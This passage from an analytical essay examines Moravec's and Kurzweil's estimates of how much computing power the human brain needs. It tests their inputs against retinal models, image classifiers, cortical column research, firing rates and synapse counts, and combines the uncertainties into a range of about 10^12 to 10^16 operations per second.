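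Both estimates rely on programs that researchers wrote for the computers they had. Moravec observed that the best programs at 1 MIPS were finely hand-crafted to get the most out of the machine. At 100 MIPS, programs could weigh their inputs against a wide range of hypotheses, using many more parameters. The amount of computing that a program used to recognise something therefore grew with the amount available. If a group of cortical neurons weighs far more possibilities than a program of the 1980s or 1990s could, then those programs understate the computing that the neurons do, and both estimates are too low.

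The two figures can agree even if both have an error of this kind. Suppose no shortcut works and a computer has to run Izhikevich's model for every neuron, at 13,000 operations per second each. Moravec's figure would then be 13 times too low and Kurzweil's about four times too low. If the computer had to run the Hodgkin-Huxley model, the figures would be too low by factors of 1,200 and 400. In both cases they would still be within a factor of three of each other.

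### How the estimates came together

Kurzweil's and Moravec's estimates differed widely when Kurzweil worked at a finer level of detail than Moravec. In his 1992 column, Kurzweil counted every connection between neurons and got 2 × 10^16 calculations per second. Moravec's published figure was then 10^13, a factor of 2,000 lower. Moravec raised his figure to 10^14 in the 1990s, which cut the difference to a factor of 200. Kurzweil still used 2 × 10^16 in *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001). He called it "conservatively high" and accepted that other estimates were higher or lower, but argued that even a change of several orders of magnitude would move his forecasts by only a few years.

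Readers saw the two men as representing different positions. In his 2007 book *Beyond AI*, which he quoted two years later on the Foresight Institute's website, the computer scientist J. Storrs Hall proposed three units of "human equivalent" processing power. The Kurzweil unit was 10^16 operations per second. The Moravec unit was 10^13.5, or about 3 × 10^13, because Hall took the midpoint on a logarithmic scale between the 10^13 and 10^14 in Moravec's books. The third unit was 10^11, the power of a top-end PC at the time, because the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky maintained that existing computers were already fast enough. Hall explained the 300-fold gap between Kurzweil and Moravec by saying that Kurzweil expected to simulate the brain neuron by neuron, whereas Moravec expected better algorithms to do some of the brain's work with less computation.

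Hall's account doesn't quite fit Kurzweil, who by 2005 was arguing that a functional simulation of each region would be enough and who used 10^16 only to be cautious. Hall also derived 10^16 in his own way. He multiplied neurons, connections and firing rates to get 10^17, then divided by ten because the brain doesn't run at full capacity. He was right, though, that Kurzweil used 10^16 in his forecasts. Hall himself preferred a figure at or below Moravec's. In the Foresight Institute's *Early retirement*, he calls 10^14 a reasonable upper bound for doing a brain's work at a functional level and guesses that the true figure is between 10^13 and 10^14.

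If either man was following the other, it was Kurzweil. Moravec had settled on 10^14 by 1998, when Kurzweil was still using a much higher number, and Moravec attributed the change to the larger size of brain neurons. Kurzweil cited Moravec's estimate in 2005 and made 10^14 the bottom of his own range, seven years before he published the recognizer calculation.

There is no sign that Kurzweil worked backwards from the answer, but he had a lot of freedom in choosing 3,000 calculations per cycle. He calls the number a conservative estimate from his own experience, so a lower one would have been just as easy to defend. Using 1,000 would have made his total 3 × 10^13, and using 300 would have made it 9 × 10^12. Someone with a target in mind can easily stop adjusting such a number when the result looks right, without intending to deceive.

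Kurzweil compared his result with the range of 10^14 to 10^16 from his earlier book as well as with Moravec's estimate. The range was an easy test to pass because its upper end is a hundred times its lower end. Shortly before the recognizer calculation, he gives 10^16 operations per second as the requirement under some of the more conservative estimates, and he doesn't treat the hundredfold difference as a problem.

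In 1989 Merkle also reported "good agreement" between his own retina calculation and Moravec's estimate. Moravec's published figure was then 10^13, a tenth of the one Kurzweil later matched. Merkle's range of 10^12 to 10^14 is wide enough to include every total Moravec has published for the whole brain.

### What the agreement can check

The two calculations still share little raw data. Moravec used the dimensions of the retina, the number of fibres in the optic nerve, the rate at which the eye processes images and the length of an edge-detecting program. Kurzweil used the number of cortical columns, the number of neurons in each, the size of a recognizer and the computation needed to run one. If Kurzweil's column count or Moravec's comparison of the brain with the retina had been off by a factor of a thousand, the totals would almost certainly have been far apart. Their agreement is a modest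 reason to trust the arithmetic and the anatomy.

Comparing the two figures is a coarse check, however. Kurzweil's count of neurons in the neocortex is nearly twice the usual one, and Moravec's first dimensions for the retina imply a brain-to-retina ratio of 30,000, but he used 100,000. Errors of this size don't show up when only powers of ten are compared. Errors in opposite directions can also cancel, as the differences in scope and in operations per neuron do here.

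A simple calculation shows how much the agreement would be worth even if the two men had worked in complete ignorance of each other. Suppose two people know nothing about the brain and each picks a figure at random between 10^12 and 10^17, with every order of magnitude equally likely. The chance that they land within a factor of ten of each other is

1 − (4/5)² = 0.36

or a little more than one in three. Two accurate methods would agree that closely almost every time. Agreement within a factor of ten is therefore less than three times as likely if both methods are accurate than if both are guesswork. Someone who began by thinking the two possibilities equally likely should end up about 74 percent confident in the methods. Because Kurzweil and Moravec chose the same level of description, and Kurzweil knew Moravec's result, the real increase in confidence should be smaller.

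Estimates that start from synapses are a better test, because they don't assume that a short program can replace a group of neurons. Carlsmith's count of 10^13 to 10^15 spike arrivals per second is centred on 10^14, so it supports both figures if one operation per arrival is enough and the rest of the cell's work adds little. Carlsmith leans towards 10^15, and his full range of 10^13 to 10^17 is a weak test because it excludes only one of the totals that Moravec and Kurzweil have given for matching the brain's function, Moravec's initial 10^12 from 1974.

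## Whether one patch of neural tissue can stand for the rest

Moravec estimated the brain's computing needs by scaling up from software for one piece of neural tissue. Carlsmith calls this the functional method. It assumes that the program does the same work as the tissue it replaces, and that the rest of the brain needs about as much computing for its size as that tissue does. It doesn't require knowing what goes on inside a neuron. Moravec couldn't test either assumption very far in 1998. Neuroscientists now know much more about the retina, and engineers have written programs that do some of the work of the visual cortex and of the areas that handle speech.

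### What the retina does besides finding edges

Moravec treated each of the million axons in the optic nerve as a detector of edges or movement. The ganglion cells those axons belong to are more varied. Virgili and Marre (2025), in *Retinal processing of natural scenes*, count 23 to 32 types in the macaque monkey and at least 32 in the mouse. Some respond to movement in one direction but hardly at all to movement in the opposite direction. One type helps an animal escape from an approaching object, and also responds when the same image comes back after the eyes have jumped. When a regularly flashing light skips a flash, some cells respond more strongly to the missing flash than to the real ones. The retina can also anticipate where a moving object is going. Idrees, Baumann and colleagues (2022), in *Suppression without inhibition*, found that the retina also contributes to the suppression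 of vision while the eyes are jumping.

This variety doesn't raise the number of signals, because the million axons already include every type, but it could raise the other two numbers in Moravec's calculation, ten images per second and 100 instructions per detection.

Moravec chose ten images per second because people can't tell separate pictures apart at a faster rate. He knew they can still see a light flicker at up to about 50 flashes per second. To detect that flicker, a program has to sample the light at least 100 times per second, once in each flash and once in each gap. Merkle used 100 samples per second in a similar calculation, so his figure for the retina, 10^10 operations per second, is ten times Moravec's.

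Merkle's estimate from the retina was about a hundred times lower than his estimate from the brain's energy use. He thought this was because an addition is a more powerful operation than passing a signal across a synapse, so the brain can perform fewer additions. He didn't choose between the methods, and gave a range of 10^13 to 10^16 operations per second for the whole brain.

The amount of computing each detection takes is harder to judge. Moravec's edge detector is close to a linear-nonlinear model, which multiplies every point of the image by a weight, adds up the results and ignores any total below a threshold. Such models predict the responses of some cell types well, and they work best when the light is uniform. They fail on natural scenes, even for primate retinas. One reason is that many ganglion cells respond to detail much finer than the patch of the image they cover. If a cell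 averaged its patch, fine black and white stripes would cancel out.

Models that capture this divide the patch into small subunits. Each subunit weights and adds up its own inputs and sets a negative total to zero, and the cell then adds up the subunits' results. Suppose a cell has 25 subunits with ten inputs each. A subunit needs ten multiplications, ten additions and one comparison, which makes 525 operations for all 25. Weighting and adding the 25 results brings the total to 575. At 100 times per second, a million such cells would need about 6 × 10^10 operations per second, or 60 times Moravec's figure for the retina. Models of responses to natural films seem to need at least one more layer.

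The retina also constantly adjusts its sensitivity, because light levels vary over a billionfold range in a day and a neuron's firing can represent only about a hundredfold range. Markus Meister told Carlsmith that a model with three variables can capture this adaptation, and he didn't expect it to add much to the computing required. Idrees, Manookin and colleagues (2024), in *Biophysical neural adaptation mechanisms*, built adaptation into artificial neural networks so that the networks could capture how the retina's responses change.

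A fuller version of Moravec's calculation would therefore probably put the retina at between 10^10 and a few times 10^11 operations per second. If nothing else changed, his estimate for the brain would then be ten to several hundred times higher.

### Programs that predict a retinal cell's spikes

Some researchers have tried to reproduce the retina's output directly by training deep neural networks, which pass an image through several layers of simple units, to predict when ganglion cells will fire. *Deep Learning Models of the Retinal Response to Natural Scenes* (2017) reported that such networks predicted a cell's response nearly as accurately as the cell's own variability allows. *From deep learning to mechanistic understanding in neuroscience* (2019) showed how one such network reproduced the response to a missing flash, the anticipation of motion and the burst of firing when a moving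 bar reverses. At the time, no other single model could do all of this and predict responses to natural scenes as well.

Carlsmith estimated how much computation two of these networks would need. Maheswaranathan and colleagues trained theirs on the responses of salamander retinal cells. The network's predictions had a correlation of more than 0.7 with the real responses, while the retina's responses to repeats of the same stimulus had a correlation of 0.8 with each other. Batty and colleagues trained theirs on primate retinal cells, and it explained about 80 percent of the variation that any model could explain.

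| Basis | FLOP/s per ganglion cell | FLOP/s for the retina | FLOP/s for the brain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec's edge and motion detectors | 10^3 | 10^9 | 10^12 to 10^15 |
| Salamander network | 10^7 | 10^13 | 10^16 to 10^19 |
| Primate network | 10^8 | 10^14 | 10^17 to 10^20 |

The range in the last column is wide because Carlsmith multiplies by a factor between a thousand and a million, depending on how the brain's size is compared with the retina's. With Moravec's factor of 100,000, the estimate for the brain based on the networks would be 10^18 or 10^19 FLOP/s.

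These figures are less certain than the ones they would replace. The salamander network needs about 2 × 10^10 FLOP to predict one cell for one second, but nearly all of that is for processing the image, and other cells that look at the same patch can share the results. The computation per cell therefore depends on how many cells share a network. With about ten cells, as in a typical experiment, each needs 2 × 10^9 FLOP/s, and the whole retina would need 2 × 10^15 FLOP/s. Carlsmith assumes 2,500 cells, one for each point of the 50 × 50 image, and gets 10^13 FLOP/s for the whole retina. For the primate network he assumes no sharing. Nobody has run either network on the scale of a whole retina, and he found it hard to picture what that would involve.

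No one has shown that the networks need to be this big. Larger networks generally predict better, and there is no agreed standard for how accurate a prediction has to be. An image classifier that Carlsmith considers elsewhere takes in 60 times as many values as the salamander network but, at ten images per second, needs only half as much computing. Classifying a picture must involve some of what the retina does, such as finding edges, but it doesn't involve predicting the timing of individual spikes, which the primate network does in steps of less than a millisecond.

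A network can also produce the right output through the wrong mechanism. The 2019 network suggested that the response to a missing flash comes from several types of bipolar cell feeding the same ganglion cell. Virgili and Marre report that later work traced the timing of the response to an amacrine cell whose inhibitory synapses weaken with use. If the network's parts don't correspond to the retina's, its size is a poor measure of how much computing the retina does.

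Carlsmith takes the networks as weak evidence that the brain needs more than 10^17 FLOP/s, but he notes that the network that imitates a single cortical neuron is also enormous. Either deep networks are a wasteful way to predict neurons, or the simpler models miss something. The networks also covered only a narrow range of small, black-and-white images, and they don't reproduce the way neighbouring cells fire together.

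### Retina and cortex

Even a perfect figure for the retina would help estimate the whole brain only if it carried over to other tissue. The review *The vertebrate retina* points out that the retina grows out of the central nervous system and has layers, as the cortex does. But its signals run almost entirely in one direction, from the light-sensitive cells to the optic nerve. In the cortex, signals also loop back, so a program simulating it can't work through the layers just once.

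The retina also has far fewer synapses per neuron than the cortex. Carlsmith cites an estimate of about a billion synapses in the retina, or ten per neuron, compared with about 10,000 per cortical neuron. If the computing required rises with the number of synapses, Moravec's hundredfold allowance for the larger size of brain neurons makes up for only part of this thousandfold difference.

Learning is probably the most serious difference. E.J. Chichilnisky, who studies the retina, told Carlsmith that the brain is probably a lot more plastic than the retina, although he thought the difference was one of degree. Moravec's edge detectors do not learn, so his estimate for the brain allows for learning only as far as the scaling happens to cover it.

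Moravec argued that vision matters so much to survival that evolution has probably packed more computation into the retina than into average neural tissue. The retina also has to be thin and transparent, so space is tighter there than in other tissue. If he was right, scaling up from the retina gives too high a figure. Meister thought the retina was no simpler than other circuits, with perhaps a hundred types of cell and nearly every known neurotransmitter. Several other retina specialists were also fairly sympathetic to scaling up. Their opinion is some evidence, but knowing the retina well doesn't help much in judging the cortex, and nobody has measured computation per gram in either.

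### Image classifiers and the visual cortex

One way to avoid this problem is to start from the cortex itself. Image classifiers are neural networks that assign a picture to a category, such as a breed of dog. Their early layers contain units that respond to edges at particular angles, much like neurons in V1, the first cortical area to receive signals from the eyes. Networks trained only to classify images also predict the firing of neurons in a monkey's visual cortex about as well as models built for that purpose.

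Carlsmith starts with EfficientNet-B2, a classifier that takes about 10^9 FLOP per image. For about 95 percent of the test pictures, the right label is among its five best guesses, and at least one person who took the same test scored 94.9 percent. People can recognise about ten images per second. If V1 has 300 million of the brain's 100 billion neurons, or 0.3 percent, the simplest version of the estimate is

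10^9 FLOP × 10 images per second ÷ 0.003 = 3 × 10^12 FLOP/s

This is a thirtieth of Moravec's figure, but it assumes that V1 only classifies images and that the classifier is as good as a person. Carlsmith drops both assumptions and instead guesses what share of the visual cortex does work comparable to the classifier's, and how much more computing a classifier would need to fully match a person.

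| Version | Share of the brain doing comparable work | Extra computing needed | FLOP/s for the brain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 10% of visual cortex (0.1 to 1% of the brain) | 10 times | 10^13 to 10^14 |
| Middle | 1% of visual cortex (0.01 to 0.1%) | 100 times | 10^15 to 10^16 |
| High | 1% of V1 (0.003 to 0.03%) | 1,000 times | 3 × 10^16 to 3 × 10^17 |

The factor of ten allows for the finer resolution of the eye. The factor of 100 is roughly the extra computing needed to run a larger classifier that copes better with unfamiliar photographs. Carlsmith admits that he pulled the factor of 1,000 "out of thin air". To get much above 10^17, one has to assume that a program covering a hundredth of V1 would need a thousand times the computing of EfficientNet-B2. He found that far-fetched, and took it as weak evidence that his main range of 10^13 to 10^17 isn't far too low.

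A later essay, *Estimating Brain-Equivalent Compute from Image Recognition Algorithms*, repeats the exercise with CoAtNet-7, a much larger classifier that takes 2.6 × 10^12 FLOP per image. The essay gives V1 280 million neurons out of 86 billion:

2.6 × 10^12 FLOP × 10 images per second × (86 billion ÷ 280 million) = 8 × 10^15 FLOP/s

The share of the brain and the number of images are almost the same as in the simplest version above, but the answer is about 2,600 times higher, entirely because of the choice of program. EfficientNet was designed to save computing, while the essay deliberately uses a state-of-the-art classifier. If only 1 percent of V1's work is comparable to classification, CoAtNet-7 would put the brain at 8 × 10^17, above the top of Carlsmith's range.

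The essayist came to doubt the comparison between V1 and a program that labels still pictures of 512 by 512 points, having realised while writing that V1 does far more. One objection is that the eye has 120 million rods, the cells that see in dim light, while the picture has only a quarter of a million points. This is weaker than it looks, because V1 receives about a million signals through the optic nerve rather than the output of each rod, and a colour picture of that size contains nearly 800,000 numbers. The other objections are stronger. The visual system pieces a scene together from a series of glances and follows how it changes over time, and a program that processes one still picture at a time does neither.

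CoAtNet-7 also allows a rough estimate of how much computing power learning takes. Training it took about 2 × 10^23 FLOP. Spreading that over the 18 years of a person's childhood and scaling from V1 to the whole brain gives about 10^17 FLOP/s, twice the essay's figure. By this estimate, a brain that learns as it goes would need over ten times the computing power of one that doesn't learn, although children don't learn to see from millions of labelled photographs.

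### Speech and translation

K. Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his work on nanotechnology, applied the same method to language in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), a report for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. Carlsmith summarises two of his comparisons. Deep Speech 2, Baidu's speech-recognition program, transcribed speech about as accurately as people at roughly 10^9 FLOP/s. Drexler assumed that this task takes more than a thousandth of the brain's activity, which puts the whole brain at no more than 10^12 FLOP/s. Google's translation system needed about 10^11 FLOP/s to translate a sentence every second. If translation uses 1 percent of the brain, the whole brain comes to 10^13 FLOP/s.

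AI Impacts' *Brain performance in FLOPS*, a collection of published estimates, quotes his conclusion that "PFLOP/s computational systems exceed the basic functional capacity of the human brain". A PFLOP/s is 10^15 FLOP/s, so his figure is at least a hundred times higher than both results.

The speech calculation would give 10^15 FLOP/s for the whole brain only if transcribing speech occupied a millionth of it, or about 86,000 neurons, instead of the assumed share. That is hard to believe of an ability that people use all day. But the comparison is weak because the tasks differ. A person who hears a sentence also takes in what it means, who is speaking and whether they sound annoyed, while Deep Speech 2 only produced the words. If transcription is a tiny part of what the brain does with speech, a tiny share might be right.

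Translation is a worse test because few brains do it and none evolved for it. Carlsmith illustrates the same problem with multiplying two long numbers in one's head, which uses a great many neurons but takes a computer one FLOP. The method works best for tasks that natural selection favored doing efficiently, such as spotting food and predators.

### How much of the cortex the task takes up

Carlsmith's biggest doubt about the estimates from vision is whether the share of cortex is a meaningful number. He compares it to asking what fraction of a horse's legs a wheelbarrow automates. It isn't clear that this question has an answer, even if one feels sure that the answer is at least a millionth. The method fits an older picture of the brain in which each area has its own job, which several of the neuroscientists he spoke to rejected. In mice, the V1 neurons that respond to images also respond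 to the animal's own movements, and their response to the same image changes with where the mouse thinks it is in a virtual corridor.

He did find one way to put a number on it. Cadena and colleagues recorded 307 neurons in V1 while monkeys looked at images. In about half the neurons, the image accounted for a worthwhile part of the variation in firing, averaging 28 percent. Networks trained to recognise objects could predict about half of that part:

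½ × 28% × ½ = 7%

If 7 percent of V1's work is comparable to classification, instead of 1 percent, the highest estimate in the table falls from 3 × 10^17 to about 5 × 10^16 FLOP/s. But the share of a neuron's firing that a program can predict doesn't measure how much of the neuron's computing the program does, because the rest of the firing might be noise or might come from the most demanding part of the work.

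What counts as human performance is also uncertain. The standard test for classifiers has 1,000 categories, while people can recognize 30,000 kinds of object by one generous estimate, as well as about 5,000 faces and particular things such as their own mug. When researchers tested older classifiers on photographs without the usual clues from background and angle, accuracy dropped by 40 to 45 percent, though a later model made up much of the loss. In another experiment, networks beat people at naming objects shown for a fifth of a second, but people generally did better once the images were distorted. Locating every object in a picture takes more computing than naming the main one. A program designed to locate them efficiently used 3 × 10^11 FLOP per image, 300 times as much as EfficientNet-B2.

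Today's programs may also be far from the most efficient ones possible. Engineers have shrunk one classifier to 1/22 of its size with a loss of 5 to 7 percent in accuracy, and one chip-maker says that between half and nearly all of the multiplications in a typical network are wasted on zeros. Such waste makes an estimate too high, but the estimated computing power would still be enough if the program did everything the tissue does. A program that leaves out part of the work can give a figure that is too low, and every program in these estimates leaves something out.

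For that reason Carlsmith gives the method less weight than adding up neurons and synapses. Among other projects, he recommends redoing Moravec's retina estimate to cover more of what the retina does, while still counting the computing needed for its tasks rather than for matching every spike. As a first step, Virgili and Marre suggest studying how much each type of ganglion cell helps with one natural task, such as a mouse catching a cricket. The scenes a mouse sees during a hunt vary much less than natural scenes in general, so a simpler model of each cell might be enough.

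## How the result changes with the counts, cycle rates and cost per cycle

Kurzweil and Moravec each multiplied three numbers, so an error in any one of them changes the answer by the same factor. Kurzweil used 300 million recognizers, 100 cycles per second and 3,000 calculations per cycle. The table below changes one of these inputs at a time.

| Input changed | New value | Calculations per second |
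|---|---|---|
| None | | 9 × 10^13 |
| Neurons in the neocortex | 16 billion instead of 30 billion | 5 × 10^13 |
| Neurons per recognizer | 50 instead of 100 | 2 × 10^14 |
| Cycles per second | 3 | 3 × 10^12 |
| Cycles per second | 30 | 3 × 10^13 |
| Cycles per second | 1,000 | 9 × 10^14 |
| Calculations per cycle | 81 (the simple recognizer worked out earlier) | 2 × 10^12 |
| Calculations per cycle | 7,000 (one for each spike that arrives) | 2 × 10^14 |
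| Calculations per cycle | 700,000 (one for each synapse) | 2 × 10^16 |

The neuron count makes the least difference. With 16 billion neurons, there are 160 million recognizers and the total is 4.8 × 10^13 calculations per second. The lowest and highest averages from studies of the cortex, 10.2 and 21 billion neurons, give 3 × 10^13 and 6 × 10^13. The number of calculations per cycle makes the most difference, because the lowest and highest values in the table are almost 9,000 times apart.

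### Are columns and 100-neuron units real?

Kurzweil got his neuron count from cortical columns, so it matters whether columns exist. Vernon Mountcastle proposed them in the 1950s after recording from the part of a cat's cortex that handles touch. Neurons above and below one another responded to the same kind of stimulus, and the responses changed abruptly about every half a millimetre across the surface. He later called the column an "elementary unit of organization" for the whole cortex. *The life of the cortical column*, a history of the idea, calls that description still controversial.

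There is good evidence for columns in some places. According to *Columnar connectome*, the tens of thousands of neurons in a column differ but respond best to the same kind of stimulus, so a single stimulus can activate the whole group. Electrodes and several kinds of imaging show this. The review *Variation and convergence in the morpho-functional properties of the mammalian neocortex* describes repeating modules in animals as distantly related as cats, rodents and the platypus. They are most common in sensory areas, but researchers have also found columns in motor areas.

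The evidence that columns are a universal building block is much weaker. *The cortical column* (Horton and Adams, 2005) reviewed fifty years of research and concluded that "the column may have no function". *Developing Concepts for Neuroscience* (Haueis and Margulies, 2026) argues that the idea has failed for reasons that better methods haven't removed. Stained cortex has no visible boundaries between columns. Mountcastle tried to solve this by proposing a much narrower unit, the minicolumn, whose cells would connect more strongly up and down than sideways. But later work found that 90 percent of the synapses connect with neurons more than a tenth of a millimetre from the minicolumn.

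Many areas aren't organised in columns. Maps of sound features often cover only some of the layers in the part of the cortex that first receives sound. Rats and squirrels, like cats, have cells that respond to lines at particular angles, but in rats and squirrels these cells don't form columns. Some squirrel monkeys lack the bands of visual cortex that favour one eye or the other, and others have them in only part of the area, but both groups have intact vision.

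Haueis and Margulies don't deny that columns exist, and they still find the idea useful for studying how the cortex develops and evolved. As a replacement building block, they discuss the canonical microcircuit, a typical pattern of connections between kinds of excitatory and inhibitory neurons. It was worked out from the visual cortex of cats and has no fixed size or edges. Nobody yet knows whether all mammals have it. Horton and Adams would give up the search for a common unit and describe the circuits of each area separately.

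None of this affects Kurzweil's multiplication, because he used columns only to count neurons, and a direct count can replace them. But he also assumed the same number of calculations per cycle for every recognizer, which is harder to justify if areas have different circuits. If 90 percent of recognizers needed 3,000 calculations per cycle and the other 10 percent needed 100 times as many, the total would be 11 times Kurzweil's figure, or about 10^15. If that 10 percent instead needed fewer calculations than the rest, the total would fall by at most 10 percent.

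The closest thing to a recognizer found so far is a group of a few dozen pyramidal neurons. Perin, Berger and Markram (2011) identified such groups by studying connections between neurons in young rats, in *A synaptic organizing principle for cortical neuronal groups*. Members of a group were typically more than a tenth of a millimetre apart, so several groups could occupy the same space. This fits Kurzweil's claim that neighbouring recognizers interweave, but the groups have fewer neurons than his recognizers.

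In *Computing the size and number of neuronal clusters in local circuits* (2013), Perin, Telefont and Markram simulated networks of 512 to 5,832 neurons to investigate what determines the size of a group. In the simulations, neurons that shared more neighbours were more likely to connect, as the earlier experiments had found. Groups were larger when neurons were more densely packed or had wider branches, but the curve fitted to the results levels off at just under 50 neurons.

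These groups contain only pyramidal cells, while Kurzweil's 100 neurons include every type, so the mismatch is smaller than it looks. The method also affects the result, because the program that sorted the simulated neurons puts every neuron into some group. Still, if a recognizer has about 50 neurons, the usual count of 16 billion neurons gives 320 million recognizers, close to Kurzweil's figure. His neuron count and his recognizer size would then both be about twice too high, and the two errors would roughly cancel.

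### How many cycles per second?

A typical cortical neuron fires far less often than 100 times per second. Carlsmith reports that recordings from living brains usually show rates between 0.01 and 10 spikes per second. Most of the experts he consulted used 1 to 10, and the research group AI Impacts has a best guess of 0.1 to 2. Some inhibitory cells can fire more than 300 times per second, but only in short bursts.

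A recognizer could still need 100 cycles per second despite the low average firing rate, because its neurons fire at different moments. At the 0.16 to 0.94 spikes per second that the cortex's energy supply allows, 100 neurons together produce 16 to 94 spikes per second. A program running at 100 cycles per second would therefore complete about one cycle per spike at the upper rate and about six at the lower.

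The number of cycles per second would have to be much higher if the brain relied on the timing of each spike to the millisecond. Running every recognizer 1,000 times per second would raise Kurzweil's total to 9 × 10^14 calculations per second. Neuroscientists still disagree about how much timing matters. Some senses clearly use it, including the hearing of owls. But Carlsmith cites a brain implant for controlling a device, where the software counted spikes in windows of 100 milliseconds for one user and 20 for another, or 10 and 50 updates per second.

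A large simulation by Izhikevich and Gerald Edelman gives another reason to doubt that precise spike timing matters everywhere. When they changed a single spike out of millions, the whole network's firing pattern changed within half a second. Real brains constantly receive such small disturbances and keep working, so they probably don't depend on the exact pattern. Carlsmith guesses that firing rates are enough in many contexts but not all.

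The total rises much less if only some tissue needs millisecond precision. If a tenth of the recognizers ran at 1,000 cycles per second and the rest at 100, the total would be 1.7 × 10^14 calculations per second, less than twice Kurzweil's figure.

Kurzweil's own theory seems to imply a lower cycle rate, since in it a signal takes a few hundredths to a few tenths of a second to move up one level. If a recognizer ran only one cycle in that time, the rate would be about 3 to 30 cycles per second, and the total would fall to between 3 × 10^12 and 3 × 10^13 calculations per second.

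But the time a signal takes to pass through a level doesn't limit how often the level can accept new input. A car may spend a day on an assembly line that finishes one every minute. The brain must overlap its work in a similar way to follow speech, because ordinary conversation contains ten or more separate sounds per second. If a level took three tenths of a second to process each sound and couldn't start the next until it had finished, it would handle only about three per second and miss most of what was said.

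The slower rates may still suit recognizers for things that change slowly, such as the topic of a conversation. A program could save computing power by updating these ten times per second, but the saving is limited because the fast recognizers still have to run. If half the recognizers ran at 10 cycles per second and half at 100, the total would be 5 × 10^13. Reaching 3 × 10^12 would require nearly all of the neocortex to work slowly.

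### What should one cycle cost?

The 3,000 calculations can be checked by counting synapses. The usual range is 1,000 to 10,000 synapses per neuron. At 7,000, each recognizer would have 700,000 synapses, and the whole neocortex would have 210 trillion by Kurzweil's neuron count. That is close to the 164 trillion that Zanichelli and colleagues consider the most precise figure, although their estimate has fewer neurons with more synapses each.

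If a program does one calculation for every synapse in every cycle, the total is

30 billion neurons × 7,000 synapses × 100 cycles per second = 2.1 × 10^16

That is about the same as the estimate Kurzweil published in 1992. He used half as many connections and twice the rate, but he also counted one calculation per connection at every step.

Most of those calculations would add nothing. At one spike per second, a synapse is idle in 99 cycles out of 100. If the program does a calculation only when a spike arrives, the total is

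30 billion neurons × 7,000 synapses × 1 spike per second = 2.1 × 10^14

Programmers already use this saving. The 2009 simulation by a group that included IBM researchers updated every neuron at each time step of about a millisecond but processed a synapse only when it received a spike.

About 7,000 spikes reach a recognizer in each cycle at one spike per second, and about 1,100 at 0.16 spikes per second. Kurzweil's 3,000 calculations lie between the two, and would allow one calculation per spike at an average rate of 0.43 spikes per second, which is within Carlsmith's preferred range of 0.1 to 1. This is better support for the figure than Kurzweil himself offered, but it leaves no calculations for learning or for working out whether each neuron fires. It also assumes that one calculation is enough to represent the effect of a spike. Carlsmith allows up to 100, which would bring the total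 back to 2 × 10^16.

### Moravec's three factors

Moravec's estimate of 10^14 depends on its inputs in the same way. The next table again shows the effect of changing one factor at a time.

| Factor | Moravec's value | Alternative | Instructions per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images per second | 10 | 100 | 10^15 |
| Instructions per detection | 100 | 300 | 3 × 10^14 |
| Size of the brain relative to the retina | 100,000 (volume) | 75,000 (weight) | 7.5 × 10^13 |
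| Size of the brain relative to the retina | 100,000 (volume) | 900 (neuron count) | 9 × 10^11 |

The value of 100 images per second comes from Merkle, and 300 instructions per detection is a reading of the "few hundred" that Moravec gave in 2000. Both raise the estimate. Both of the other ratios lower it, the one based on neuron count by a factor of more than 100. Moravec's choices therefore partly offset one another, because his images per second and instructions per detection are at the low end of the plausible values and his ratio is at the high end.

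The middle values of the ranges on a logarithmic scale (where the middle of 10 and 1,000 is 100) are about 32 images per second, 170 instructions per detection and a ratio of 9,500. With a million detections per image, these give a total of 5 × 10^13 instructions per second, half of Moravec's figure. Using the lowest value of every factor in the table gives 9 × 10^11, and using the highest gives 3 × 10^15.

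The choice between weight and neuron count matters even within one species, although far less. A group led by Roberto Lent counted the neurons in five women's brains, and Goriely lists the figures for each. The lightest brain weighed 1,014 grams and had 72 billion neurons, while one of 1,386 grams had only 62 billion. Scaling by weight would give the heavier brain 37 percent more computing power, and scaling by neuron count would give it 14 percent less. Five brains are too few to establish a general relationship, but there is no sign among them that weight is a good stand-in for neuron count.

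### Combining the uncertainties

Changing one input at a time doesn't show how uncertain the whole estimate is, because all of the inputs could be wrong at once. Taking logarithms helps, since it turns the multiplication into a sum:

log(total) = log(recognizers) + log(cycles per second) + log(calculations per cycle)

Suppose each of Kurzweil's inputs has a standard deviation, measured in orders of magnitude, so that the true value has about a two in three chance of lying within that distance of his estimate. A standard deviation of 0.5 is a factor of about three, and a standard deviation of 1 is a factor of ten. Reasonable values are 0.5 for the number of recognizers, 0.5 for the cycle rate and 1 for the calculations per cycle.

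If the errors are independent, some will usually cancel others, so the typical error of the total is smaller than their sum. The rule is to square each one, add the squares and take the square root:

√(0.5² + 0.5² + 1²) = √1.5 ≈ 1.2

If the errors also follow a bell curve, the true value has a 90 percent chance of lying within 1.645 times this distance, or about 2 orders of magnitude in either direction. For a central estimate of 10^14, the range is 10^12 to 10^16.

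Moravec's inputs give much the same range, four orders of magnitude. His image rate could plausibly vary by a factor of ten, his instruction count by a factor of several, and his ratio of brain to retina by a factor of 100, so typical errors of 0.5, 0.5 and 1 order of magnitude suit these inputs too.

Two-thirds of the combined variance comes from the error in the cost per cycle, so better data on the other inputs would help little. Knowing the exact number of recognizers would reduce the typical error only from 1.22 to 1.12, and the top of the range from about 10^16 to 7 × 10^15. Halving the error in the cost per cycle would reduce the typical error to 0.87, and the range would run from 4 × 10^12 to 3 × 10^15.

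The typical errors are judgements, and different choices would give a different range. Doubling all three would double its width to eight orders of magnitude. The calculation is most useful for showing which inputs matter, and that conclusion would not change with any reasonable change in the numbers.

### Inputs that depend on one another

The inputs are not fully independent. Larger recognizers would be fewer, but each should need more calculations because it has more neurons to imitate. If a recognizer had 50 neurons instead of 100, the 30 billion neurons would make up 600 million recognizers. If each needed 1,500 calculations per cycle, half as many as before, the total would still be 9 × 10^13 calculations per second. The total would double only if each still needed 3,000 per cycle.

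The computation needed to model a recognizer probably rises with its size, but less than proportionally. Kurzweil argues that a large group can be simpler to model than its members. If he is right, errors in the size of a recognizer partly cancel in the total. They would cancel completely if computation rose in proportion to size.

The range narrows if the errors in the number of recognizers and in the computation each one needs are negatively correlated. With a correlation of −0.5, the typical error of the total falls from 1.2 to 1 order of magnitude, and the 90 percent range becomes about 2 × 10^12 to 4 × 10^15.

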